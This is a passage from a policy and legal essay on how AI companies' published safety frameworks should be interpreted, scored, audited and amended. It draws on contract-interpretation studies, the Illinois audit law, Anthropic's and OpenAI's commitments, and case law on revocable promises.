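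A prosecutor might also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's own monitoring, contrasts OpenAI's opening claim about "activating" safeguards with its later admission that they might appear to fall short. This case would be weaker than one for failing to follow the framework, because OpenAI disclosed the gap in the same document and SB 53 excuses misstatements made reasonably and in good faith.

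Mowshowitz believes OpenAI did break the law, but he raises a fair concern about enforcing it. A fine would punish OpenAI for making a relatively good commitment and being honest about not meeting it, while a company that had promised less would face no penalty. He also doubts that a fine of a few million dollars would have persuaded OpenAI to delay the model by even a day.

California could meet much of this concern by deciding what the clause means separately from what penalty to impose. The better reading is that the framework required OpenAI either to have the misalignment safeguards or to show that the model lacked autonomy, and on the public evidence OpenAI probably did neither. If the case reached court, a judge could adopt that reading and still impose little or no penalty for the period before OpenAI recognised the problem. Other developers would then know how a court reads such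 a clause, and could not plausibly claim surprise if they relied on the same argument.

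## How far independent readers agree on what a text requires

OpenAI called its clause on misalignment safeguards ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin wrote that it did not look ambiguous to him. Two of the five views depend on readers usually agreeing. The objective theory gives a single answer only if most reasonable readers understand a text in the same way, and the view based on technical standards does so only if engineers would reach the same verdict from the same evidence. Psychologists and lawyers have used insurance contracts to test whether readers agree, and two research teams have scored AI companies' promises in ways that bear on the same question.

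### People expect others to read a text as they do

Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, questioned 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park. Each person read about one of two insurance claims, both of a kind that had divided the courts. In one, workers testing sandblasting equipment developed a lung disease from contaminated sand, and readers had to say whether "pollution" caused it. In the other, dynamite at a ski lodge damaged a neighbour's house, and readers had to say whether "earth movement" caused the damage. They then guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

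On the pollution question, 45 per cent of readers said yes, 42 per cent said no and the rest couldn't decide. Those who said yes guessed on average that 60 per cent of people would agree with them, and those who said no guessed 63 per cent, so both groups wrongly thought they were in the majority. On the earth movement question, 40 per cent said yes and 40 per cent said no, and both groups again guessed that more than 60 per cent would agree with them. It made no difference whether a "yes" helped the insurer or the policyholder, so sympathy for one side doesn't explain the result.

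Solan and colleagues also gave the stories to 64 judges at a conference. The judges agreed with each other more than the laypeople did, with 61 per cent seeing no pollution and 71 per cent seeing no earth movement. But seven judges, 23 per cent of those who read the earth movement story, did see earth movement, and on average they thought 71 per cent of judges would agree with them. A judge who overestimates agreement in this way may call a term clear, and so never consider the outside evidence or apply the canon against the drafter. Solan and colleagues recommend that judges treat disagreement among courts as evidence of ambiguity. An Ohio court took that position in 1934, but in 1992 the Sixth Circuit, applying Ohio law, insisted on judging the wording for itself.

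The experiment covered only two terms, both chosen because courts had split over them, so it can't show how often readers disagree about an ordinary clause. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, tested 25 insurance terms on 1,380 people recruited online. They wrote three versions of each of 46 scenarios: one they thought the policy clearly covered, one they thought it clearly didn't, and one they thought was open to dispute. In the disputed versions, people overestimated the share of others who agreed with their answer by 15 percentage points on average.

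Readers in this second experiment had more help because the policies defined each term. Wind damage, for example, meant damage from winds of at least 55 mph. People still disagreed about whether that included damage from waves the wind had driven into a house. Agreement varied widely between clauses, and the researchers could not explain why. They had expected nearly everyone to reject the claims they considered clearly not covered, but only 72 per cent of answers rejected them. Waldon and colleagues conceded that they had probably shown some false consensus themselves when they wrote the scenarios.

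People who draft safety frameworks are likely to make the same mistake, and adding a definition may not prevent it. The comparison is imperfect because laypeople reading about burst pipes differ from security engineers reading about model weights. The judges agreed with one another more than the laypeople did, which suggests that shared training helps, though Solan and colleagues tested only about thirty judges on each story.

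### Settling meaning by survey

If one reader can't tell how others understand a contract term, a court could survey them. In *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017) proposed that courts use a large representative sample and adopt the meaning that a majority supports. They tried the method on five real contract disputes and argued that it suits consumer contracts best. American courts have used surveys for decades in trademark and unfair-competition cases.

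In a follow-up article, Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues required a clear majority of respondents to agree on a term's meaning, and would otherwise treat the term as ambiguous. Without this refinement, 51 per cent of respondents could fix the meaning for the other 49. Under either version, the laypeople's answers about pollution would have left the term ambiguous, so a court would have turned to the canon against the drafter. Researchers can also show different respondents different wordings to learn whether another phrase would have produced a consensus.

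A survey would have suited the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, since most people have some idea of what it means to release a product to the public. It would suit OpenAI's safeguards clause less well, because respondents would have to read a table and an appendix to give informed answers. A survey also can't supply a missing threshold, because it would measure respondents' attitudes to risk, not what OpenAI meant by "acceptable levels".

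In *“A Major New Move” in Contract Interpretation*, Hoffman (2017) asked whether surveys are worth their cost, and whether the answer depends on the kind of contract. The cost is easier to justify for a safety framework than for most contracts, because a company applies the same wording to one model after another.

### Two attempts to score AI companies' promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

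These scores measure how much a company has promised, not whether it kept its promises. The researchers gave less credit for vague wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will". Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk it would tolerate, and the researchers noted that thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

In the study by Stelling and colleagues, one researcher gave the first scores in three of the four areas and a second did so in the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were "minimal". The team doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed with the first scores. Even a high rate of agreement would not have shown that independent readers converge, because the reviewers were checking scores that somebody else had already given. Stelling and colleagues disclose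 that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They published a quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so another team could score the same texts without seeing the original scores and then compare the results.

Until somebody does, readers should treat the 54 per cent with some caution. It combines the highest of twelve scores on each criterion. If the scores contain random errors, the highest will often be one that was too high by chance, so the real figure is probably somewhat lower.

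Comparing the results with another ranking doesn't help much. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20. But AI Lab Watch also counted what the companies did outside their frameworks, so the gap doesn't measure how differently two people would read the same text.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to measuring how far independent readers agree. Sixteen companies had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two of them independently answered every question for every company (480 answers each), using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company satisfied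 53 per cent of the questions, and OpenAI had the highest score, 83 per cent.

The two scorers gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6 per cent. All four researchers discussed the other 117 and agreed on a final score for each. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, and some of it to companies' uneven documentation of their work. The scorers were colleagues who refined the criteria together as they went, so two strangers given only the White House text would probably have agreed less often.

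Unlike Stelling and colleagues, Wang and colleagues gave vague promises the benefit of the doubt. They credited a company for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if its other conduct conflicted with the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company that makes a vague promise and takes a small step towards it could therefore score badly in one study and well in the other.

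### How much agreement is luck

Two auditors who tossed coins would agree about half the time. Statisticians therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the auditors agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave the same proportion of each answer but their judgements were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

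Suppose two auditors judge the same ten clauses in a company's framework. Each decides that the company kept seven and broke three, and they agree on eight. By chance, both would say "kept" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of clauses and "broken" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 58 per cent. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the auditors achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

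The result depends heavily on how often they say "kept", even though they agree on eight clauses every time.

| Clauses each auditor considers kept | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 7 of 10 | 58% | 0.52 |
| 9 of 10 | 82% | −0.11 |

In the last row, each auditor found one breach, but they found different ones. They therefore agreed on eight of the ten clauses, and a company could truthfully announce 80 per cent agreement even though its auditors had agreed on neither breach. Ten clauses are also too few to estimate the agreement rate precisely, since eight agreements out of ten are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

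The same correction makes the White House study look less reassuring. The final scores averaged 53 per cent. If each scorer said yes at that rate, they would have agreed by chance on about half the cases, which gives a kappa of about 0.51. Wang and colleagues called their raw agreement substantial, but this kappa counts as moderate on a widely used scale. The estimate is rough because the scorers' first answers may have had a different average.

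Kappa measures agreement across a whole set of judgements, so it can't identify which clause caused the disagreement. To test a single clause, a company could give a dozen competent readers the clause and several invented sets of facts, and ask each reader separately whether the company had complied. Because everyone has the same facts, a split must come from the wording or from the readers. Asking the readers for their reasons helps to show which. If one side overlooked a definition, the clause may be fine, but if both sides can defend their answers from the text, the company should rewrite it.

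If independent readers disagree about what a clause requires, the verdict on the company will depend on which auditor it gets. The company's own staff will probably disagree too, so the clause won't reliably tell them what to do. A clause is easy to rewrite before publication. In April 2025, OpenAI could have tested its safeguards clause by asking readers to apply it to a model rated High in cybersecurity whose autonomy was uncertain. Some readers would probably have required the safeguards and others not, and one more sentence would have settled the question ten months before the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex.

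When independent readers apply a clause to invented cases, their agreement shows less about the clause than their disagreement would. They may agree completely about a promise that hardly matters, and they will agree about most clauses if the cases are easy. The test needs hard cases, preferably written by someone other than the clause's author.

### Language models as readers

Recruiting a dozen experts for every clause would be slow, while language models could answer the same questions in minutes. In 2024 the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed "generative interpretation", in which courts would use language models to help work out what a contract means. That year Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit consulted ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case about an in-ground trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* objects that a question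 like Newsom's assumes one correct answer. A survey would show that readers were evenly split, but a chatbot may confidently give only one side's reading.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that most critics have doubted that a model can reliably answer questions about what a text means. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi took five questions from Arbel and Hoffman's work, generated 2,000 paraphrases of each, and found that the models' answers depended considerably on the phrasing. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) put 138 of Waldon and colleagues' insurance scenarios to 15 models, phrasing each question in nine ways. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same answer for all nine phrasings.

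That figure exaggerates the problem somewhat. One phrasing asked whether the model disagreed that the claimant was not covered, which would confuse many people too. Most of the models were also small, and one was GPT-2, from 2019. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. With the plainest phrasing, and a cut-off fitted to the human data, its answers matched the majority of human readers 83 per cent of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61 per cent of the time. Purushothama and colleagues consider an error rate of one in six too high for a tool that courts might rely on.

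Newer models do much better on a different test. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would have settled, and offered four possible outcomes. The hidden clause determined the correct answer. The 465 laypeople chose correctly 55 per cent of the time and the 48 lawyers and judges 59 per cent, while six leading models averaged 88 per cent. On 119 further contracts, the models averaged 87 per cent, and all six chose correctly for 87 of the 119.

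Their answers still depended partly on how the researchers asked. For another set of contracts, Arbel and Hoffman asked separately whether each party should win, and in about 15 per cent of disputes the result changed depending on which party the question named.

Models can also agree and be wrong. One of the three contracts was for bottles made for a tea company, and a follow-up question was about the price the manufacturer could charge for unwanted stock. Of the 84 runs in which a model answered the main question correctly, none got the price right, and 81 produced the same wrong answer. Models that have learned from much the same text may share their mistakes, so six models don't count as six independent readers.

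Safety frameworks are probably harder for models than most contracts. Even without seeing the contract, the models chose correctly 68 per cent of the time, which suggests that they rely heavily on knowing the usual terms of such deals. They scored 98 per cent on promissory notes, which follow standard templates, but 61 per cent on indemnification provisions, which parties negotiate individually. Companies have published few safety frameworks, and these differ considerably. The hidden clauses also had right answers because somebody had written them. Arbel and Hoffman say their test reveals little about terms that the parties deliberately left open.

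A company could still use models to find weak wording before it pays for human readers. It could give several models the draft clause and the invented facts, vary the phrasing of the question, and ask it once on behalf of the company and once on behalf of a critic. If the answers differ, the drafters should review the clause. If they match, the company still needs the human trial, partly because some of the best models are made by the companies whose promises are being tested.

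## Who should decide whether a company complied

OpenAI's internal experts had already decided that the company had complied with its safety commitments when the Midas Project accused it of breaking them with GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither side could make the other accept its answer, and California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating. If careful readers can disagree about what a clause requires, whether a company is found to have complied may depend on who has the authority to decide.

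Deciding whether a company complied can involve three jobs. The first is finding the facts, such as how widely OpenAI's staff used the model and how the company monitored them. The second is settling what the promise means, for example whether a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require the safeguards. The third, if the promise contains a word like "adequate", is judging whether the safeguards were good enough. An engineer who can read the monitoring logs will find the facts better than a judge, but has no special skill at interpreting a disputed clause.

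### Seven possible deciders

| Decider | Access to facts | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Does the ruling bind, and is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company officers | Full | None | High on the models | Days | Binds staff; the company chooses what to publish |
| Board | Mostly what officers report | Partial | Varies | Days or weeks | Binds the company; usually private |
| Hired reviewer | Whatever the contract allows | Limited, since the company chooses and pays | High if well chosen | Weeks or months | Not binding; often public only if the company agrees |
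| Statutory auditor | A legal right to relevant material | Better, but the company still chooses and pays | Few qualified candidates | Yearly | Not binding; redacted report is public |
| Regulator or attorney general | Company reports, plus what it can compel | High, though exposed to politics | Often limited on AI | Months or years | The European Commission can fine; state attorneys general must sue |
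| Court | What the parties present | High | High on language, low on AI | Years | Binding and public |
| Standing expert panel | Depends on its mandate | Depends on who appoints it | High | Weeks or months | Depends on its mandate |

The people with the best access to the facts usually have the most to lose from a finding of breach. Company officers have wide discretion over their own policies, and directors depend heavily on what those officers tell them. An outside reviewer can criticize the company bluntly but has no power to stop it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, but Anthropic remained free to carry on.

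A court can order a company to pay a penalty, but by the time it rules, the company may have replaced the model several times.

### What Anthropic has arranged

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it kept the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review covers procedure, not "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could check whether Anthropic kept its promises to publish its risk reports on time and give the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, but would not judge whether the risk was low. Anthropic chooses the reviewer. It does not promise to publish the result, and it does not say what happens if the reviewer finds a breach.

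External reviews of risk reports examine substance more closely. Reviewers comment on whether a report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with its main claims, and whether the redactions were justified. Heavily redacted reports must be reviewed. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a public or private review of any risk report. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. It had not yet requested a review when The Next Web covered the August report.

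Anthropic requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in the company and that the individuals involved have no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The reviewers see the report with almost no redactions and may publish anything except confidential information. METR had less freedom in its October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

The timing of the outside review is weaker, because the reviewers will usually be commenting on a decision the company has already made. They receive the report after the company's officers have approved it, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust see the report, and may later require this.

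### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require audits. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, which could make it hard for the auditor to document a disagreement.

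The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general can ask to see the report, but that access is also "with redactions", so the official who enforces the law may not see the most important evidence. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the legislature expected the state to obtain some.

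The company pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest", and an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient even if they own no shares in the company.

Auditors will also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that trade groups called the requirement premature because there were too few auditors and too few agreed methods. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill anyway. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations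 over the RAISE Act.

An unfavourable audit does not itself lead to a penalty, because the attorney general would still have to sue. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies commission a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early.

### What "substantially complied" means

The Illinois act does not define this phrase either. Another bill in the same legislature, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, would have had the auditor assess whether the developer "has complied" with its protocol. The extra word in the enacted text presumably matters, and the contract doctrine of substantial performance is the obvious place to look for its meaning.

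The best-known case is Jacob & Youngs v. Kent, which New York's highest court decided in 1921. A builder had built George Kent a country house for more than $77,000, under a contract that called for pipe made in Reading, Pennsylvania. Months after moving in, Kent learned that some of the pipe came from other factories, and he refused to pay the last $3,500 or so. Replacing the pipe would have meant tearing out finished walls, and the builder offered evidence that the other pipe was just as good.

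Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for a four-to-three majority, held that Kent had to pay. The builder had broken the contract, but an omission "both trivial and innocent" did not justify withholding the whole balance. Kent could deduct only the resulting loss in the house's value, which was close to nothing. Cardozo told courts to weigh the purpose of the term, the excuse for departing from it and the harshness of insisting on it. He would not have excused a deliberate breach or a change that defeated the contract's purpose. The dissenters thought Kent was entitled to the pipe he had ordered, whatever his reasons for wanting it.

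An auditor who followed Cardozo would consider how important the broken commitments were, not just how many there were. Suppose a company keeps 38 of the 40 commitments in its framework. If it broke the other two by publishing a report three days late and training 90 per cent of staff instead of all of them, it substantially complied. If one of the two was the promise to hold a model back until its safeguards were ready, the company did not substantially comply, because that promise is the main reason for having the other 39.

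An auditor has less reason to overlook a deviation than Cardozo had in the pipe case. Anyone could compare two pipes, but a company that replaces one safeguard with another often can't prove that the substitute works as well. Cardozo was also trying to spare the builder a loss out of proportion to the mistake, and a critical audit report does a company much less harm than that.

Substantial compliance is probably not a defence if the state sues. The legislature used that phrase only for the auditor's report and told companies to "comply with" their frameworks without qualification. A company with a favourable audit could still be penalised for a deviation the auditor considered minor, though a court would probably give the audit some weight.

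### Designs for a better review

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish checking whether a company followed its framework (a compliance review) from assessing whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough (an adequacy review). They compare six kinds of firm that could check compliance. The four biggest accounting firms know a lot about compliance reviews and handling secrets but little about advanced AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR understand advanced AI but have less experience handling secrets, and had never conducted a compliance review when the paper was written. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that a company hire an accounting firm with an evaluator as its subcontractor.

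Homewood and colleagues do not include skill at interpreting a disputed text among their five criteria for choosing a reviewer. They rate law firms, whose lawyers have that skill, low on AI expertise and include them in none of their three suggested arrangements. They also count legal privilege as an advantage, though it can keep a law firm's findings confidential, which benefits the company but hardly the public.

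Those arrangements would establish very different things. In the "minimalist" one, an accounting firm reviews documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces that a review took place. Such a review can't show that staff followed the written procedures. In the "comprehensive" one, the reviewers also interview staff and inspect technical systems. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

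Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may go easy on a large client and that employees may keep quiet for fear of retaliation. They also note that giving a reviewer access to secrets creates a security risk. One study found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They add that some commitments are so vague that nearly any conduct would satisfy them, and checking compliance with these could become a formality.

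Brundage and colleagues concentrate on how much confidence an audit can justify. Their four levels of assurance differ in time, access and cost.

| Level | Typical duration | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
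| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new methods of evasion |

An auditor at the first level can't really tell whether a company followed its framework, because the auditor largely takes the company's word for what it did. An auditor needs at least the second level to detect that practice differed from policy, and could do so only in the areas examined. The Illinois act does not specify a level. Its access rules seem to allow the second, but an audit at that level could cost as much as the maximum penalty for a company's first failure to have an audit.

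Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft and have their objections recorded, and an arbitrator could resolve the remaining disputes. A separate body would inspect the auditors, as one has done for American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. Brundage and colleagues suggest judging audit quality partly by whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, but they concede that nobody has a generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI. At present, auditors might well reach different conclusions as a result.

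### Can an auditor avoid interpreting the promise?

Checking whether a company followed its published framework sounds like a smaller task than judging whether its models are safe. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends the Illinois audit partly because the auditor only has to make that check. But the center adds that nobody can meaningfully audit a commitment such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

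Some promises, such as Anthropic's timetable for risk reports, leave an auditor little to interpret. But an auditor of OpenAI in February 2026 would have had to decide whether the company's safeguards clause applied to a model that might lack autonomy before judging whether the company had complied. An auditor who accepted OpenAI's answer would still have been interpreting the clause, by deferring to the company.

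Even a review confined to procedure can require interpreting vague terms. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a heavily redacted report if it concludes that a model covered by the report "crosses the threshold" for automated research. In November Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. Read literally, perhaps no current model crosses the threshold, because the rate of progress is the company's. But the purpose of the clause favors requiring the review, since outside scrutiny matters most once AI is speeding up research. Anyone who checks next year whether Anthropic followed its procedures may have to choose between these readings. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy, but Anthropic has not said whether the procedural reviewer must accept the officer's interpretation.

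When a company promises not to launch without adequate safeguards, an auditor has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Because "adequate" is vague, the auditor may be tempted to check only that the right people met and declared them adequate. That check would be a fair test of a promise to review adequacy before each launch, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards were adequate.

Auditors can also interpret a promise without anyone noticing. Homewood and colleagues describe a method that translates the framework into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In their invented example, the objective is to keep a model's safety case accurate after release, and the five controls include two staff members assigned to monitor it and a quarterly review of threats. A company could have all five in place while its safety case was badly wrong.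 Under this proposal, the company or a firm it hires writes the list of controls and so decides what the promise requires.

Unless a promise is already very precise, an auditor has to interpret it, but can do so openly. When a clause has two plausible meanings, the auditor can report the result under each. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the report might have said that OpenAI fell short if a High rating alone was enough to trigger the commitment, but complied if autonomy was also necessary and OpenAI's proxy tests were good enough to rule it out. Everyone would then have known which question a court had to answer. This works less well for a vague word, which has no short list of meanings. In that case, the auditor should describe the safeguards and the evidence for them, and say plainly if no standard exists for calling them adequate.

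### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft tried giving experts a decision about a vague term, although money rather than safety was at stake. Their partnership had long included a clause under which Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies dealt with the term. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves much open to dispute. According to news reports, a 2023 agreement instead required systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. That test is more definite, but a company might meet it with AI that falls well short of the charter's description.

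In October 2025 the companies changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 whatever the panel decided, which limited how much depended on the panel. The announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or what test it would apply.

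Six months later the two companies removed most of what was left. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* describes an amendment under which the payments run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies, which seems right, since neither the payments nor the licence now appears to depend on AGI. Both companies could afford first-rate lawyers and any expert they wanted, but they still preferred fixed dates to a panel's opinion on AGI.

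A date can't replace every safety decision, because a model may become dangerous earlier or later than anyone expected. But the episode suggests that a safety panel, unlike the AGI panel, would need the power to open an inquiry itself. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so the AGI panel protected Microsoft against a premature claim and could wait until OpenAI made one. A company usually gains by not declaring that its model has crossed a danger threshold, so a safety panel that had to wait for a declaration might never meet.

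### Matching the decider to the job

An auditor with a legal right of access, working at the second level of assurance or above, is well suited to establishing the facts. Company staff know the facts sooner and should report them, but an outsider has little reason to accept their account unchecked. An attorney general can compel documents, but usually only after something has prompted an investigation. A yearly audit, by contrast, may uncover a breach that nobody suspected.

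Courts are better suited to deciding what a disputed clause means. Judges routinely interpret unfamiliar documents, and a published ruling tells other companies how similar wording will be read. Courts are slow, so in the meantime officials could publish their own reading of common phrases, which would give companies notice before anyone tried to punish them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants the Illinois agency that administers the act to issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. That guidance could also cover recurring terms in frameworks.

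Neither a court nor an ordinary auditor is well placed to decide whether safeguards are adequate when no technical standard exists. A judge would have to choose between opposing experts, as the court in *LabMD* feared. A standing panel could develop a consistent approach over many cases and publish its reasons, and a court could then check whether those reasons were sound without redoing the science. A specialist regulator could do the same job, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors. Neither the Illinois act nor Anthropic's policy creates such a panel. Until one exists, company officers will make most of these decisions. Even with a panel, they would still have to make the initial decision, because a launch can't wait months for a ruling.

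Panel members should have no stake in the answer, unlike the token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes. Such people would be hard to find. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. For audits, they would bar the lead auditor from holding shares in the company under review but let other specialists take part if they disclose theirs. Disclosure alone is probably too weak for a panel that could hold back a product. Members would have to give up their shares in the company and in its competitors, whose shareholders may profit from a strict ruling.

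## When a company may change what it promised

Anyone judging whether a company kept a promise must first know which version applies. METR's list of common elements in safety frameworks includes conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy, so the document that contains a promise usually also provides a way to change it. A company could therefore avoid breaking a promise by changing it just before it falls due.

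### Clarification, amendment and release

A company clarifies a promise when it explains what the words already meant, and amends the promise when it changes what it will require in future. The company releases itself from a promise when it drops a duty after the condition that triggers it has been met, such as a duty to protect a model that has already crossed a threshold.

A clarification can fairly apply to past conduct, because the duty was the same all along. This gives companies a reason to call other kinds of changes clarifications too. An outsider can check the label by applying the old and new wording to the same facts. If a careful reader of the old text would have reached a different answer, the company has changed the promise. On the better reading of OpenAI's safeguards clause, the company's launch-day note about GPT-5.3-Codex fails this check, and its effect was to release OpenAI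 from a duty.

### Promises that one side can rewrite

An illusory promise leaves the person who makes it free to do nothing. "I will sell you my car unless I change my mind" commits the seller to nothing, so a court won't enforce it. A policy that a company can change at any moment is close to an illusory promise.

In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), customers sued a film rental chain for sharing their rentals with their Facebook friends. Blockbuster's terms required arbitration, but also let Blockbuster change the terms whenever it liked. A federal judge in Texas held that the arbitration clause was illusory, because nothing stopped Blockbuster from changing it after a dispute began. In *In re Halliburton* (2002), the Supreme Court of Texas enforced an arbitration programme that an employer could also change unilaterally. Halliburton had to give ten days' notice before ending the programme,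 and could not use an amendment to affect a dispute it already knew about. A company's power to amend a promise therefore doesn't by itself make the promise worthless, but it can if the company may amend the promise retroactively.

Changing an existing contract normally takes both sides' agreement, and a safety framework has no other side. The closest California case is *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), which concerned an employer's policy. In 1986 Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other positions if their jobs disappeared, and that it would keep this policy unless some change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that it would end the policy the following April to compete better. A divided Supreme Court of California held that an employer could end such a policy even though the stated condition had not occurred, as long as the policy had been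 in force for a reasonable time and the employer gave reasonable notice and did not interfere with vested benefits. The court didn't consider the promise illusory, because Pacific Bell had to honour it until it ended the policy.

The FTC has applied a similar limit to policies that companies publish for their customers. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information. It rented the information out anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was an unfair practice, and the company settled. The case is a useful comparison for a safety framework because Gateway's customers had not negotiated the policy either, although they had relied on it when they gave the company their information.

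### Reliance and revocation

Reliance can make a promise enforceable even without a bargain. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, set out in section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a promise binds if the promisor should reasonably have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. In *Feinberg v. Pfeiffer* (1959), a Missouri company's directors promised a long-serving employee $200 a month for life whenever she chose to retire. She retired eighteen months later. After about seven years the company cut the payment to $100, and an appeals court enforced the original promise because she had given up her job in reliance on it.

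A researcher who turned down another job because an AI company had promised to pause might make a similar argument. It would be harder to win because the company had warned that it would revise its policy. Even if the researcher won, a court would be more likely to award lost wages than to order a pause. Members of the public would have an even weaker case, since few could show that they did anything because of a safety framework. Legislators may have relied on these frameworks when they held back from stricter laws, but section 90 was not designed for that kind of reliance.

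International law offers a better test for promises to the world at large. Under the International Law Commission's guiding principles, a state may not arbitrarily revoke a declaration that binds it. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms on revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1984), the International Court of Justice enforced a promise to give notice. In 1946 the United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction in a declaration that it could end on six months' notice. On 6 April 1984 it announced that the declaration would no longer cover disputes with Central American states, effective immediately. Nicaragua sued three days later over American support for the rebels known as the Contras. The court held that the United States had been free to leave out a notice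 period but, having included one, could not ignore it when Nicaragua was about to sue.

### Musk v. OpenAI

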